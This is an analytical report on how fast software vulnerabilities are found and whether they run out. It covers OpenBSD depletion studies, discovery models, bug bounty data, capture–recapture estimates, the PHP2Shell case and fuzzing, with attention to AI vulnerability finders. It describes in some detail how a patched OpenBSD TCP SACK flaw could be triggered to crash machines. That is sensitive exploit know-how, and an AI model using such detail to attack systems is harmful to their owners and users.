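| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.066 | 0.030 | 33.8 | no estimate |

The study's main estimates come from the logarithmic model, and both are less reliable than they appear. A rate of 0.031 vulnerabilities a day means one is found every 32 days, which is close to the other two models' results. Ozment nevertheless gives the waiting time as 42.5 days and does not explain the difference.

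The 58.4% is harder to interpret because the logarithmic model has no finite total number of vulnerabilities to take a percentage of. Ozment took the figure from a score called the purification level, which equals one when a program has no vulnerabilities. Ozment noted that the score's formula is undefined for models with an unlimited number of faults, which usually include the logarithmic model. The model's estimate that the discovery rate fell by 47% in four and a half years is a safer result to report.

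Even that fall in discoveries might have been chance. Finders made 19, 17, 17 and 13 independent discoveries in the four full years from 1998 to 2001, and two in the first five months of 2002. Judging by these counts, the average discovery came about 2.8 months before the midpoint of the record. The Laplace test would have required about 3.7 months to reject a constant rate, so Ozment could not reject one and called the results inconclusive.

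### A falling rate in old code

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter extended the record to November 2005 and moved its start to version 2.3, released in May 1998. They considered this version the first truly stable release with consistent records of vulnerabilities, and they called any code or vulnerability that predated it foundational.

Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years, 87 (62%) were foundational. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since version 2.3, so old code contributed vulnerabilities roughly in proportion to its size.

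Half of the known foundational vulnerabilities were found more than 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3. The true median is at least that long, because any still undiscovered would raise it.

This time the reporting rate clearly fell, from 58 foundational vulnerabilities in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. Most of the change was in finds that came in quick succession, as gaps of 25 days or less dropped from 39 to 13 while the number of longer gaps hardly changed. The decline was statistically significant on the Laplace test by the end of the sixth year.

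The longer record also shows that the end of the earlier one was misleading. Two finds in the first five months of 2002 might have looked like the tail of a discovery curve, but finders reported eight foundational vulnerabilities in the six months after version 3.1 came out that May, and six more in the following six months.

Ozment and Schechter again tried seven models, including exponential ones, and only the logarithmic model passed their tests. It estimated the discovery rate at 0.051 a day in 1998 and 0.024 in 2005, and the purification level at 67.6%, which they read as the share of foundational vulnerabilities already found. That would imply a total of about 129, with 42 not yet found. But a logarithmic curve with those two rates reaches more than 42 further finds in less than six years and keeps rising. The model's forecasts of the next find may have been good, but they do not support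 an estimate of how many vulnerabilities were left.

At the end of the study, the discovery rate was one vulnerability every 42 days, which gave about a 51% chance of going four weeks without a discovery. The rule in the worked example requires a 95% chance. If the rate had kept following the logarithmic curve, OpenBSD's old code would not have met that rule until about 180 years after version 2.3 came out. It fell this far short even though OpenBSD had a better reputation for security than almost any other system of its size.

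People who ran the current version of OpenBSD saw a smaller improvement, because new code brought new vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter's table lists when each vulnerability entered the system and when it was fixed. Fixes of foundational vulnerabilities fell from about 16 a year in the first seven release periods to 8 a year in the last eight, while fixes of all vulnerabilities fell only from about 21 a year to 17. Version 2.4 alone brought 14 known vulnerabilities in 420,000 new or altered lines, nearly four times as many per line as the foundational code. It introduced new security features, including the encryption library OpenSSL, which may have attracted extra attention from people looking for vulnerabilities. Across the releases, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of code that changed and the number of vulnerabilities it contained.

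### Why the studies disagree

Ozment and Schechter wrote their paper partly in reply to Rescorla and presented the falling rate as contradicting his earlier result. Comparing the records suggests that the disagreement is narrower.

| Software | Length of record | Vulnerabilities | Clear fall in the discovery rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 6.8 years | 111 | No |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 7.0 years | 106 | No |
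| FreeBSD 4.0 | 3.2 years | 39 | No |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 2.8 years | 51 | No |
| OpenBSD 2.2 | 4.5 years | 68 | No |
| OpenBSD 2.3 | 7.5 years | 87 | Yes, by the end of year six |

(Ozment and Schechter refer to Red Hat 6.2 instead of 7.0, and report that Rescorla did find a decline there, though one with other possible explanations.)

OpenBSD itself showed no clear fall after four and a half years. The FreeBSD and Red Hat records were shorter still and contained fewer vulnerabilities, so they could easily have been too small to show a decline as slow as OpenBSD's. A lack of data cannot explain the results for Windows NT and Solaris, whose records were long and contained more than a hundred vulnerabilities each.

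Ozment and Schechter blame poor data for Rescorla's failure to find a decline. ICAT often failed to list older versions of a program that a vulnerability affected, which made the vulnerability look newer than it was. Rescorla knew about this problem and had found 96 entries with incomplete version lists. But for a fixed product such as Windows NT 4.0, the error should create a false decline. Late in the product's life, finders would report a flaw in its successor, ICAT would omit the old version, and the flaw would not be counted for that version. Incomplete version lists also add noise, which makes any trend harder to detect, but this bias cannot explain why Rescorla found no decline.

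Changes in the code are a more promising explanation. Rescorla treated Windows NT 4.0 as a fixed product and ignored its service packs, the large updates that Microsoft issued between versions. If a service pack introduced a vulnerability, his analysis would count it as present from the start, and a steady supply of these could hide the depletion of the original ones. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by using the source code to determine when each vulnerability was introduced.

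Their method had biases, some of which would make the decline look steeper. When an outside supplier fixed several flaws in one update, they counted one vulnerability. They also left out reports about old versions of OpenBSD if the current version was not affected, so their data excluded any flaw that a rewrite of the code had already removed.

Neither side could measure search effort. Ozment describes an explosion of interest in computer security between 1997 and 2002, and thinks far more people were probably looking for vulnerabilities at the end of that period than at the beginning. If so, the extra searchers would have partly hidden any depletion, and the OpenBSD estimates are too pessimistic. But Rescorla pointed out that the total number of finds in ICAT had been fairly stable since 1999. He also noted that people may lose interest in a program as it ages, which would lower the rate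 of finds even without depletion.

Later researchers tried to measure effort indirectly. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and found that the number of people committing fixes changed in proportion to the number of fixes. That could mean that more people find and fix more vulnerabilities, or that a project assigns more people when more reports come in, and counting people after the fact cannot distinguish between these explanations.

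OpenBSD was also an unusual choice because its developers were so careful. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably would not either. But a decline in vulnerability discovery in OpenBSD is weak evidence of a similar decline in Windows.

The OpenBSD study is still the better evidence on depletion because it recorded how old each flaw was and separated old code from new. It supports a halving of the discovery rate in old code over several years. Rescorla's data are consistent with a decline that slow.

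### Models built for vulnerabilities

A year after the second OpenBSD study, *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) argued that most research on such models was theoretically unsound because it treated entries in public databases as failures in a controlled test. Besides the problems of effort and changing code, Ozment criticised the assumption that finds are independent. When somebody discovers a new class of vulnerability, such as the integer overflow, a burst of similar finds follows. Ozment had tried to remove this dependence from the OpenBSD data by grouping related flaws, but later tests showed that finds of some types remained dependent. He also pointed out that when testers imitate ordinary use, most of the faults that survive are in rarely used code, where outside finders may then look.

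Ozment thought that researchers would probably never be able to account for search effort, because outsiders report many of the vulnerabilities and nobody records how long they searched. A model could at most describe discovery under the conditions that produced its data. He wrote, "If that environment changes, then we cannot rely upon the model." Releasing a powerful AI finder to everyone would be such a change.

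Other researchers designed curves specifically for vulnerabilities. The best known is Alhazmi and Malaiya's logistic model, which assumes that the discovery rate depends both on how many vulnerabilities are left and on how many people have already found:

dm/dt = A·m·(B − m),

where m is the number of finds so far, B the eventual total and A a constant. The solution is

m(t) = B / (B·c·e^(−ABt) + 1),

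with c set by the starting conditions. This curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly while few people use or understand the product, then steeply, and flattens as the vulnerabilities run out.

There is good evidence for the slow start. Ozment saw no vulnerabilities found in OpenBSD 2.2 during its first month, then a discovery rate that rose for some time, and Rescorla saw similar rises in other products. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied the period between a version's release and the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability. It called the initial quiet period a honeymoon and attributed it to finders' unfamiliarity with the code. A new product can therefore have a low discovery rate only because nobody has learned how to attack it yet. A release rule that sets only a maximum rate would approve such a product on its first day, so the rule should also require that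 the rate has already risen and fallen. A search by a new AI system might also start slowly, while its operators learn how to set it up and check its reports.

A model may fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Ozment complained that the literature relied too much on fit, although Alhazmi and Malaiya did test some forecasts and were satisfied with them. Massacci and Nguyen published a broader independent test in 2014, judging the models on both fit and prediction for several versions of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. A straight line was the best choice for the first six to twelve months after a browser's release, and the logistic models did better for older versions. A straight line means a constant discovery rate, so the best model for new releases did not assume that vulnerabilities were running out.

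A more recent approach, used in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation* by Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, measures the effort instead of assuming it constant. In 2022 they attacked a practice website called Juice Shop and recorded the time they spent on two scanning tools and on manual work. They found 43 vulnerabilities in eight sessions. Their model estimates from the data how much each kind of work changes the probability of finding a vulnerability in a session. They fitted several versions of the model to the first seven sessions and forecast the total after the eighth.

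The best of the new model's eight versions was off by about 0.3 vulnerabilities, compared with 2.4 for the logistic model on calendar time. But replacing calendar time with total time worked reduced the logistic model's error to 1.3, and only three of the eight versions beat that. With only one session to forecast, at least one of the eight was likely to do well by luck. The website's makers had also deliberately filled it with vulnerabilities. Still, the experiment suggests that effort is worth recording, and a company that runs an AI finder can do that far more easily than the maintainers of a public database.

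Sorrentino and colleagues also describe earlier work that extended the logistic model to two successive versions of a program, using the Apache web server and the MySQL database. The extension addresses a weakness of single-version models, which don't account for the vulnerabilities a new version usually inherits from the old one. It does not account for changes in who is searching or what tools they use.

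### OpenBSD after 2005

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities, 114 of them found after the period Ozment and Schechter studied. Those 114 amount to about eight a year, compared with nearly nineteen a year between 1998 and 2005. The two studies counted somewhat differently, but a drop this large is probably real.

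Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenBSD has become more secure with age, though its developers do not necessarily write safer code than before. The number of vulnerabilities per million lines fell in almost every release, while the number in newly added code varied without a trend.

Their measure of residual vulnerabilities makes the improvement look more certain than it is. For each date, they count the vulnerabilities that were in the code then and were fixed later, up to 2020. As the date approaches 2020, less time remains to find vulnerabilities, so the count has to fall towards zero regardless of how many the code contains. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the true figures for recent releases may be higher.

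Finders reported few vulnerabilities for a long time before version 5.3 came out in May 2013. Three releases later, in version 5.6, the density rose, with nine vulnerabilities in new code and six more found in old code. An observer in early 2013 who took this lull to mean that the vulnerabilities had run out would have been wrong about at least those six.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much older flaw that Anthropic's model found in 2026. The flaw could be used to crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that delivers most internet traffic. It was in the handling of selective acknowledgements (SACK), which let a computer that receives data report exactly which ranges have arrived, so that the sender repeats only what is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a new acknowledgement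 arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gap that has been filled and, if necessary, adds a new one at the end of the list.

The attack combines three mistakes:

1. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start.
2. If one acknowledgement both deleted the only gap and added a new one, the system tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and crashed. This should have been impossible, because the start of the range would have to lie both before the gap and after the last byte acknowledged so far.
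3. TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit integers that wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign. If an attacker chose a start about two billion away from the real data, the subtraction overflowed and both conditions came out true.

OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch on 25 March.

Carlini and colleagues call the flaw 27 years old. A developer added SACK on 17 November 1998, and OpenBSD's list of changes places it in version 2.5, released on 19 May 1999 (OpenBSD, 1999). The flaw was therefore in neither version 2.2 nor version 2.3. The estimates of 58.4% and 67.6% do not cover it, because both studies deliberately excluded anything that entered the code after those versions.

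The vulnerability would not have refuted either estimate even if it had been in the older code. Both estimates allowed for dozens more vulnerabilities. The logarithmic curve from 2005 still predicts a discovery rate of between three and four foundational vulnerabilities a year in 2026, so finding only one in a year is consistent with it.

Ozment and Schechter reported that six vulnerabilities introduced in version 2.5 had been found by November 2005. Half of those found within six years were found within 445 days. Ozment and Schechter warned that this median rested on very few cases and on the gross simplification that every vulnerability had been found within six years. The SACK flaw was at least the seventh from that release, and finding it took more than twenty times as long as the median.

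The flaw also survived repeated work on the same small part of the system by people who understood the code well enough to find or repair other faults. In August 1999 developers added checks on the list of gaps and corrected an error in the arithmetic on TCP's byte numbers. Tenable's *CVE-2005-0960* (2005) records other SACK flaws in versions 3.5 and 3.6 that let an attacker exhaust the machine's memory or crash it. In 2019 researchers reported another, and Check Point Research's *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* describes the fix, which limited the list to 128 gaps. The flaw that survived lets an attacker crash a machine but, as far as Carlini and colleagues report, not take it over.

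A single old flaw cannot show how many others remain, so the rest of the search is more informative. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000, and obtained several dozen further findings, of which the SACK flaw was the most critical. At the rate of the 2010s, people took several years to report that many vulnerabilities. Some of the findings may turn out to be minor or mistaken, and Carlini and colleagues do not say when the faults entered the code. To test the estimates from 2005 and 2006, somebody would have to trace each fault back to the release that introduced it and count how many were already there in May 1998, as Ozment did by hand for the earlier findings.

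## Bug bounty programmes and duplicate reports

A bug bounty programme is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its software. These outsiders, called security researchers, choose which programmes to join, what to examine and when to stop. Most programmes pay only the first person to report a given flaw, and some pay nothing and rely on researchers who want to build a reputation. Programme records cover many more finders than the OpenBSD studies did, and they give the date and often the payment for each find, but not how long anyone searched.

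The numbers also depend on what a programme treats as a find. By June 2025, an AI agent called XBOW had submitted 1,060 reports to HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the programmes had judged about 640 (72%) of 886 closed reports to be genuine, and that the software's owners had fixed 130. By XBOW's own count, 208 of the genuine reports duplicated earlier reports by others, which leaves about 430 new ones. An analyst could plot a discovery curve from any of these counts.

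### Thirty-five programmes on HackerOne

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the 35 public programmes on HackerOne that published the date and amount of each reward, from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. Another 45 public programmes did not publish these details, and HackerOne does not disclose how many private programmes it runs. The paper's title comes from a saying by the open-source advocate Eric Raymond.

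Reports usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. The weekly number of reports therefore fell to about 40% with each tenfold increase in a programme's age. Some programmes differed. Twitter's rate hardly fell, and the social network VKontakte's peaked months after launch.

This decline is much slower than the 1/t limit that Brady and colleagues derived for an unchanging program under steady testing. If it continued, it would eventually break that limit, because the total number of reports would keep growing as t^0.6. New code or additional researchers probably kept the reports coming. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the way people schedule their work, and attract others to it, also slowed the decline.

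They also found that the share of researchers who reach a kth paid find in one programme falls as k^(−1.85), while the total reward of those who reach it grows as k^1.40. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff. The table shows the values at the tenth find, with the first find set to 1, for these curves and the corresponding ones for all programmes together.

| At the tenth find | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
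|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers who get there | 0.014 | 0.089 |
| Total reward so far | 25 | 17 |
| Expected payoff | 0.35 | 1.5 |

Researchers therefore do better by moving between programmes than by staying in one. Maillart and colleagues attribute this to each researcher having particular skills and a particular way of thinking, so that finding more flaws becomes much harder once the researcher has found those that suit them. They present this as support for Brady and colleagues' argument that every new tester gives a program a slightly different environment.

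On the fitted curve, 28% of researchers with one find go on to a second, and 82% of those with nine go on to a tenth, so the figures don't quite show that a researcher's chances fall with each find. The percentage presumably rises because those who reach nine are more skilled or more persistent than average. A limit on the number of finds per person would be better evidence that skills run out. The study reports such a limit, but gives it as about 40 rewards in one programme in the text and about 400 in a caption. The data also don't distinguish researchers who chose to leave after two finds from those who could not find a third.

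### Newcomers and rival programmes

Across the 35 programmes, the number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues conclude that programmes should put more effort into recruiting new researchers than into keeping those who have already done well.

That advice fits the experience of Brady and colleagues, who saw new testers quickly find important bugs that the old team had missed. The exponent supports the advice less than it seems to. The data consist of paid rewards, so they probably leave out researchers who searched and found nothing. If so, every researcher in the data has at least one find by definition, even if someone else would have found the same flaw a week later. A product with many vulnerabilities is also likely to attract more researchers.

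Newcomers have since become far more numerous. According to Lbath and colleagues, the CVE records that name a finder credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. The number of these records grew by a factor of 2.1 and the number of finders by 2.6, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. Publicly available AI models are a plausible reason for the influx, though most records don't name the tools used.

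New programmes also draw researchers away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,212 monthly counts of the reports a programme received. (Thirty-five programmes could not have supplied that many counts by February 2016, so the regression must cover more programmes or a longer period.) After allowing for lasting differences between programmes, they found that each launch in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to a programme that had itself just started.

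They had expected the oldest programmes to lose most, but the loss was greatest for young programmes and fell to zero at about 16 months of age. Perhaps the researchers most interested in novelty had already left the older programmes. Higher rewards at the new programmes seemed to increase the loss, though this effect was weakly significant and appeared in only one version of the regression.

In general, programmes that paid more received more reports. However, the study uses a single average reward for each programme over the whole period, so it cannot show what happens when a programme raises or cuts its rewards. Better-paying companies may have received more reports because they had larger products or more prestige.

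### What a falling count can mean

Suppose that 100 researchers search a product with 300 vulnerabilities, and that each researcher has a 0.05% chance per month of finding any given one. The programme receives 15 new reports a month. Later the rate falls to 7.5 a month, which could have happened in at least three ways.

| What changed | Researchers | Hours each | Vulnerabilities left | Reports a month | Reports a month if effort recovers |
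|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fixed half the vulnerabilities | 100 | Unchanged | 150 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Half the researchers left for a new programme | 50 | Unchanged | 300 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Lower rewards made everyone work half as long | 100 | Halved | 300 | 7.5 | 15 |

The number of reports per researcher would show that people had left, but it would not distinguish depletion from lower rewards. Reports per hour of searching would separate those two. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours, which they name as one of the main limits of their study.

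Managers sometimes deliberately reduce the number of reports they receive. Maillart and colleagues suggest that a programme could lower its rewards when it has more reports than it can handle, and curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026. A release rule based on the number of reports would be easiest to satisfy when maintainers were overwhelmed.

The same researchers can also run out of flaws they know how to find while many others remain. Higher rewards and longer hours would then uncover few new flaws, but the number of reported flaws would rise again if someone with different skills joined. For an AI developer, a new kind of tool might have the same effect.

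Bounty payments provide information that a count of finds does not. In the HackerOne data, total payments grew in proportion to the number of finds raised to the power 1.27, so the thousandth find would cost about three and a half times as much as the tenth. This is consistent with a product's easy flaws running out, but companies may also have raised rewards to keep researchers interested or paid more for severe flaws.

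Ozment had earlier proposed a scheme that would make prices easier to interpret. As Maillart and colleagues describe it, the reward for a vulnerability starts at R₀ and rises steadily until somebody reports one, and only the first reporter is paid. Researchers can wait for a higher reward, but they risk somebody else reporting first. If the reward reaches $100,000 without a report, that is stronger evidence that vulnerabilities are hard to find than a month without reports at a fixed $500. It would still not rule out that somebody had found one and expected to sell it for more on the black market.

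### Two finders and the flaws they share

Duplicate reports offer a more direct way to estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

Let N be the unknown number of vulnerabilities. One finder reports n₁ of them, another reports n₂, and m appear on both lists. If the second finder is as likely to discover a flaw that the first one found as any other flaw, the first finder's share of the second list should be about the same as its share of the whole:

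m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, and therefore N ≈ n₁·n₂/m.

If one finder reports 100 vulnerabilities, the other reports 80, and 20 appear in both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80/20 = 400. Together they have found 160, so about 240 remain. Unlike an estimate from a discovery curve, this one needs no assumption about how the discovery rate changes over time, and neither finder has to search until new discoveries become rare.

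The estimate is quite uncertain even if the assumption holds. A standard correction for small samples lowers it from 400 to about 390, with a 95% range of roughly 260 to 510. Late in a search, when a release decision is likely, finders report far fewer flaws. If two finders report three and two flaws in a month, with none in common, the uncorrected formula divides by zero.

Similarity between the finders is a more serious problem. Suppose similar training leads them to look in the same places, so they find 40 of the same flaws instead of 20. The estimated total drops to 200, and the estimated number still unfound drops from 240 to 60, although nobody has fixed any flaws.

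To see how large the error can be, let pᵢ be the chance that the first finder discovers flaw i and qᵢ the chance that the second one does, with averages p̄ and q̄. Provided the two searches are otherwise independent, the expected overlap is the sum of the products pᵢqᵢ, and the formula gives approximately

N/(1 + c), where c = cov(p, q)/(p̄·q̄).

If the same flaws are easy for both finders to detect, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example with 40 shared flaws, if the true total is 400, c equals 1 and the estimate is half the true total. If the finders specialise in different kinds of flaw, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high.

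The formula can badly underestimate the total even when two finders neither communicate nor share training. One variant of the worked example has 200 easy vulnerabilities and 1,000 that take five hundred times as long to find. If two finders search that product separately for 60 weeks, each will discover about 196 vulnerabilities, including about 181 that the other also discovers. The formula then gives a total of 213. Together the finders have already discovered 211, so the formula implies that only one or two remain, when the true number is about 989.

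Bounty rules, by contrast, raise the estimate of remaining flaws by reducing the recorded overlap between finders. A duplicate usually earns nothing, so researchers have good reason to avoid areas that many others are searching and not to report flaws they think somebody has already reported. Fixes also reduce the overlap, because a second finder who starts after developers have repaired a flaw cannot rediscover it. In a clean test, both finders would search the same version of the code without seeing each other's results, and the testers would record every find.

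Software inspections come closer to those conditions, because several inspectors can read the same document separately. In 2000, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared capture–recapture estimates with the known number of defects in inspected documents. With too few inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. They recommended methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Those methods need several inspectors because they use the number of defects found by one person, by two and so on. Several copies of one AI model would not be adequate substitutes, since they are likely to miss the same flaws.

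A developer may not need to know N. The ratio m/n₂ is the share of the second finder's discoveries that the first finder had already made. In the original example it is 20/80, so if attackers search much like the second finder, defenders would already know of roughly a quarter of the flaws attackers find. This estimate holds even if some flaws are far easier to find than others. XBOW's results give a real example of such a ratio, since about a third of its genuine reports were duplicates.

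If two teams use the same model in the same way, a heavy overlap in the vulnerabilities they find would mean real protection against an attacker who works that way too, but it would be little evidence of protection against one with a different workflow. The developer should therefore compare the defenders' finds with those of teams told to search as differently as possible.

### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

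Governments and companies that keep vulnerabilities secret have long had a similar interest in how likely others are to find them. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate from Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (RAND Corporation, 2017) that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. Ablon and Bogart obtained information on about 200 exploits from a private source and checked whether the underlying flaws had become public. This method would miss anyone else who found a flaw and kept it secret, so the true rate of rediscovery could be higher.

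Herr, Schneier and Morris reached a much higher figure in the same year in *Taking Stock*. From public records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, they estimated that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities are discovered by at least two separate finders within a year.

That figure may not apply to secret stocks. Public bug trackers contain flaws in popular products that many people are examining at once, whereas a private group has reason to keep exploits that others are unlikely to find. A duplicate in a tracker also may not be an independent discovery, because a published fix or a new testing tool can lead several people to the same flaw. The two studies may both be roughly right about the vulnerabilities they counted.

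The difference matters for Rescorla's condition for publishing a vulnerability, p(D + E) > D. Here p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw unaided, D is the damage from attacks after publication, and E is the extra damage while only an attacker knows of the flaw. The table bases p on each annual rate, with the rate held constant over five years and every rediscovery attributed to an attacker. The last assumption favours publication because it raises p.

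| Annual rediscovery rate | Chance of rediscovery within five years | Publishing pays if E is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 2.9 × D |
| 15% | 56% | 0.8 × D |
| 20% | 67% | 0.5 × D |

Duplicate counts also depend on how long flaws stay open. Lbath and colleagues found that Chrome's developers took a median of 50 days to fix outside reports between 2020 and 2023, but 16 to 26 days in 2026 for reports that named an AI system as the finder. At a rediscovery rate of 20% a year, about 3% of flaws would receive a duplicate report within 50 days and 1.2% within 20 days. A project that fixes flaws faster will record fewer duplicates, even if finders are just as likely to discover the same flaws.

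All these rates date from before capable AI finders were widely available. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), a former head of the Go programming language's security team, argues that maintainers and attackers can now get much the same findings by running a model themselves, so keeping a report confidential protects users far less than it used to. Valsorda quotes William Woodruff, who triages well over a dozen reports a week and says that a project can now ban somebody who sends poor reports and wait for a better AI-written report of the same vulnerability.

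Neither gives a count of duplicates, but some projects already act as if rediscovery were likely. According to Lbath and colleagues, Linux maintainers ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as public.

If Valsorda is right that overlap is high, fixes made during early access would cover much of what attackers with the same model would find. But any vulnerability still unfixed at release would also be easy for many attackers to find at about the same time.

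### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run PHP, a programming language for web servers. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on those servers. The Hacker News explains that the flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be exposed even if its own code was secure.

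Several groups found the same flaws in PHP. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif told PHP about them on 11 August, and that OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them while auditing PHP. Lbath and colleagues count three parties that reported the same flaw within six weeks. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that at least one other party finds a given flaw within six weeks is about 0.7%. At 20% a year, it is about 2.5%.

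The flaws drew attention because they were severe and in software that several expert teams were auditing at the time, so this case does not show that rediscovery rates have risen everywhere. It is also unclear how independent the discoveries were. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says that Calif found the flaws through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gave open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models, and that OpenAI, Wiz and another organisation "later verified" the discovery. Greig reports that the other groups found the flaws themselves. Even if they did, teams that work with the same models on the same code are poorly suited to a capture–recapture estimate.

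The overlap was complete for these two flaws, so the formula would give a total of 2 × 2/2 = 2, with none left to find. The teams presumably found other flaws in PHP too, so a proper estimate would need their full lists. The Hacker News reports that PHP has also warned of another unpatched flaw, CVE-2026-115560, that lets attackers run code.

One of the two flaws had already come up in 2024, during PHP's first external security audit in several years. As Greig recounts, the developers could not agree on a fix that avoided breaking existing software or creating new problems. They also knew of no way to use the flaw to run code, so work on it repeatedly stalled. Calif's report in August 2026 was partly a duplicate, but it showed the flaw's full impact and made the fix a priority. A programme that counts only new flaws would have given that report little weight.

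Attackers may also have rediscovered the flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. According to Greig, rumours first appeared on social media around 19 October, and Calif then published a video by mistake. The earliest attackers could have found the flaws themselves or learned of them through a leak, since software distributors had received the patch in advance. The PHP Foundation examined several exploits circulating on the evening of 20 October and found that none worked.

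Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after PHP's developers released the patches. Many servers could not install them because they covered only version 8.2 and later. A VirusTotal analysis cited by Greig found PHP at 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of which were running versions that no longer receive updates. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

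## Fuzzing and what happens when a new kind of tool arrives

Fuzzing means repeatedly running a program on automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes and other errors. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018) say in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* that it is popular because it is simple, easy to start using and successful at finding real vulnerabilities. Fuzzing also suits the study of discovery curves because its operator can count every input, whereas the managers of a bounty programme don't know how long anyone searched.

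Early fuzzers generated inputs blindly. Coverage-guided fuzzers, which spread in the mid-2010s with AFL and libFuzzer, use feedback from the program. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) describes the procedure. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool of samples, changes it at random and runs the program on the result, recording which parts of the code run. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the input. If the input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool to build on later.

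Suppose a flaw sits behind a check that a file begins with four particular bytes. Blind guessing needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to pass the check. If the program compares the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, and a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the input that got there. The fuzzer then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly a thousand in all, plus any that change other parts of the file. Blind guessing can therefore take up to four million times as many attempts to find the same flaw.

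Code that had seemed well tested now yielded many new vulnerabilities. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, recalls that once AFL and libFuzzer were good enough, they were sure to find a fair number of vulnerabilities in almost any code that could take the form of a parser, which reads structured data. Gaynor adds that people tend to assume future discovery rates will match past ones. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed servers' private keys, went unfixed for two years and, according to Ding and Le Goues, later became a standard demonstration of what fuzzers can find.

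### OSS-Fuzz

Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed important open-source projects since 2016. Developers write fuzz targets, which are small functions that pass generated data to their program. Google's machines then test new versions continuously, discard duplicate findings and report the rest.

Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in 316 projects up to October 2020. About half mainly make a program crash or hang. Only 2% were writes outside a buffer, which can let an attacker run code. CVE records pointed to only 98 of the bugs, so a discovery curve drawn from the public CVE catalogue would have missed nearly all of them.

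OSS-Fuzz detected the median bug five days after it entered the code. Ding and Le Goues report that detection times follow an exponential distribution, as they would if all faults were equally easy to find, which Goel and Okumoto assume. However, the goodness-of-fit test that Ding and Le Goues cite gave a p-value below 10^(−308), which normally means that the data do not fit. The median also varies by type of bug, from 1.8 days for memory leaks to 32 days for bugs that make a program time out.

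*Regression Greybox Fuzzing* (Zhu and Böhme, 2021) describes the typical course of projects that join OSS-Fuzz, based on about 23,000 bug reports. A new project usually receives two or three reports a day at first, then the rate drops to three or four a week and stays there. Overall, 77% of the bugs were regressions, meaning a recent code change had introduced them. That share rises from 20% for a project's first bug to 92% after a few hundred reports.

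These figures imply that reports of older bugs fell from about 14 a week to about 0.3, roughly a fiftieth of the early rate, while total reports fell only to about a fifth of theirs. Fuzzing therefore seems to have removed most of the old bugs that these fuzzers could find. A release rule that required four weeks without a report of any bug, old or new, would still not be met, since the chance of such a gap at 3.5 reports a week is about one in a million.

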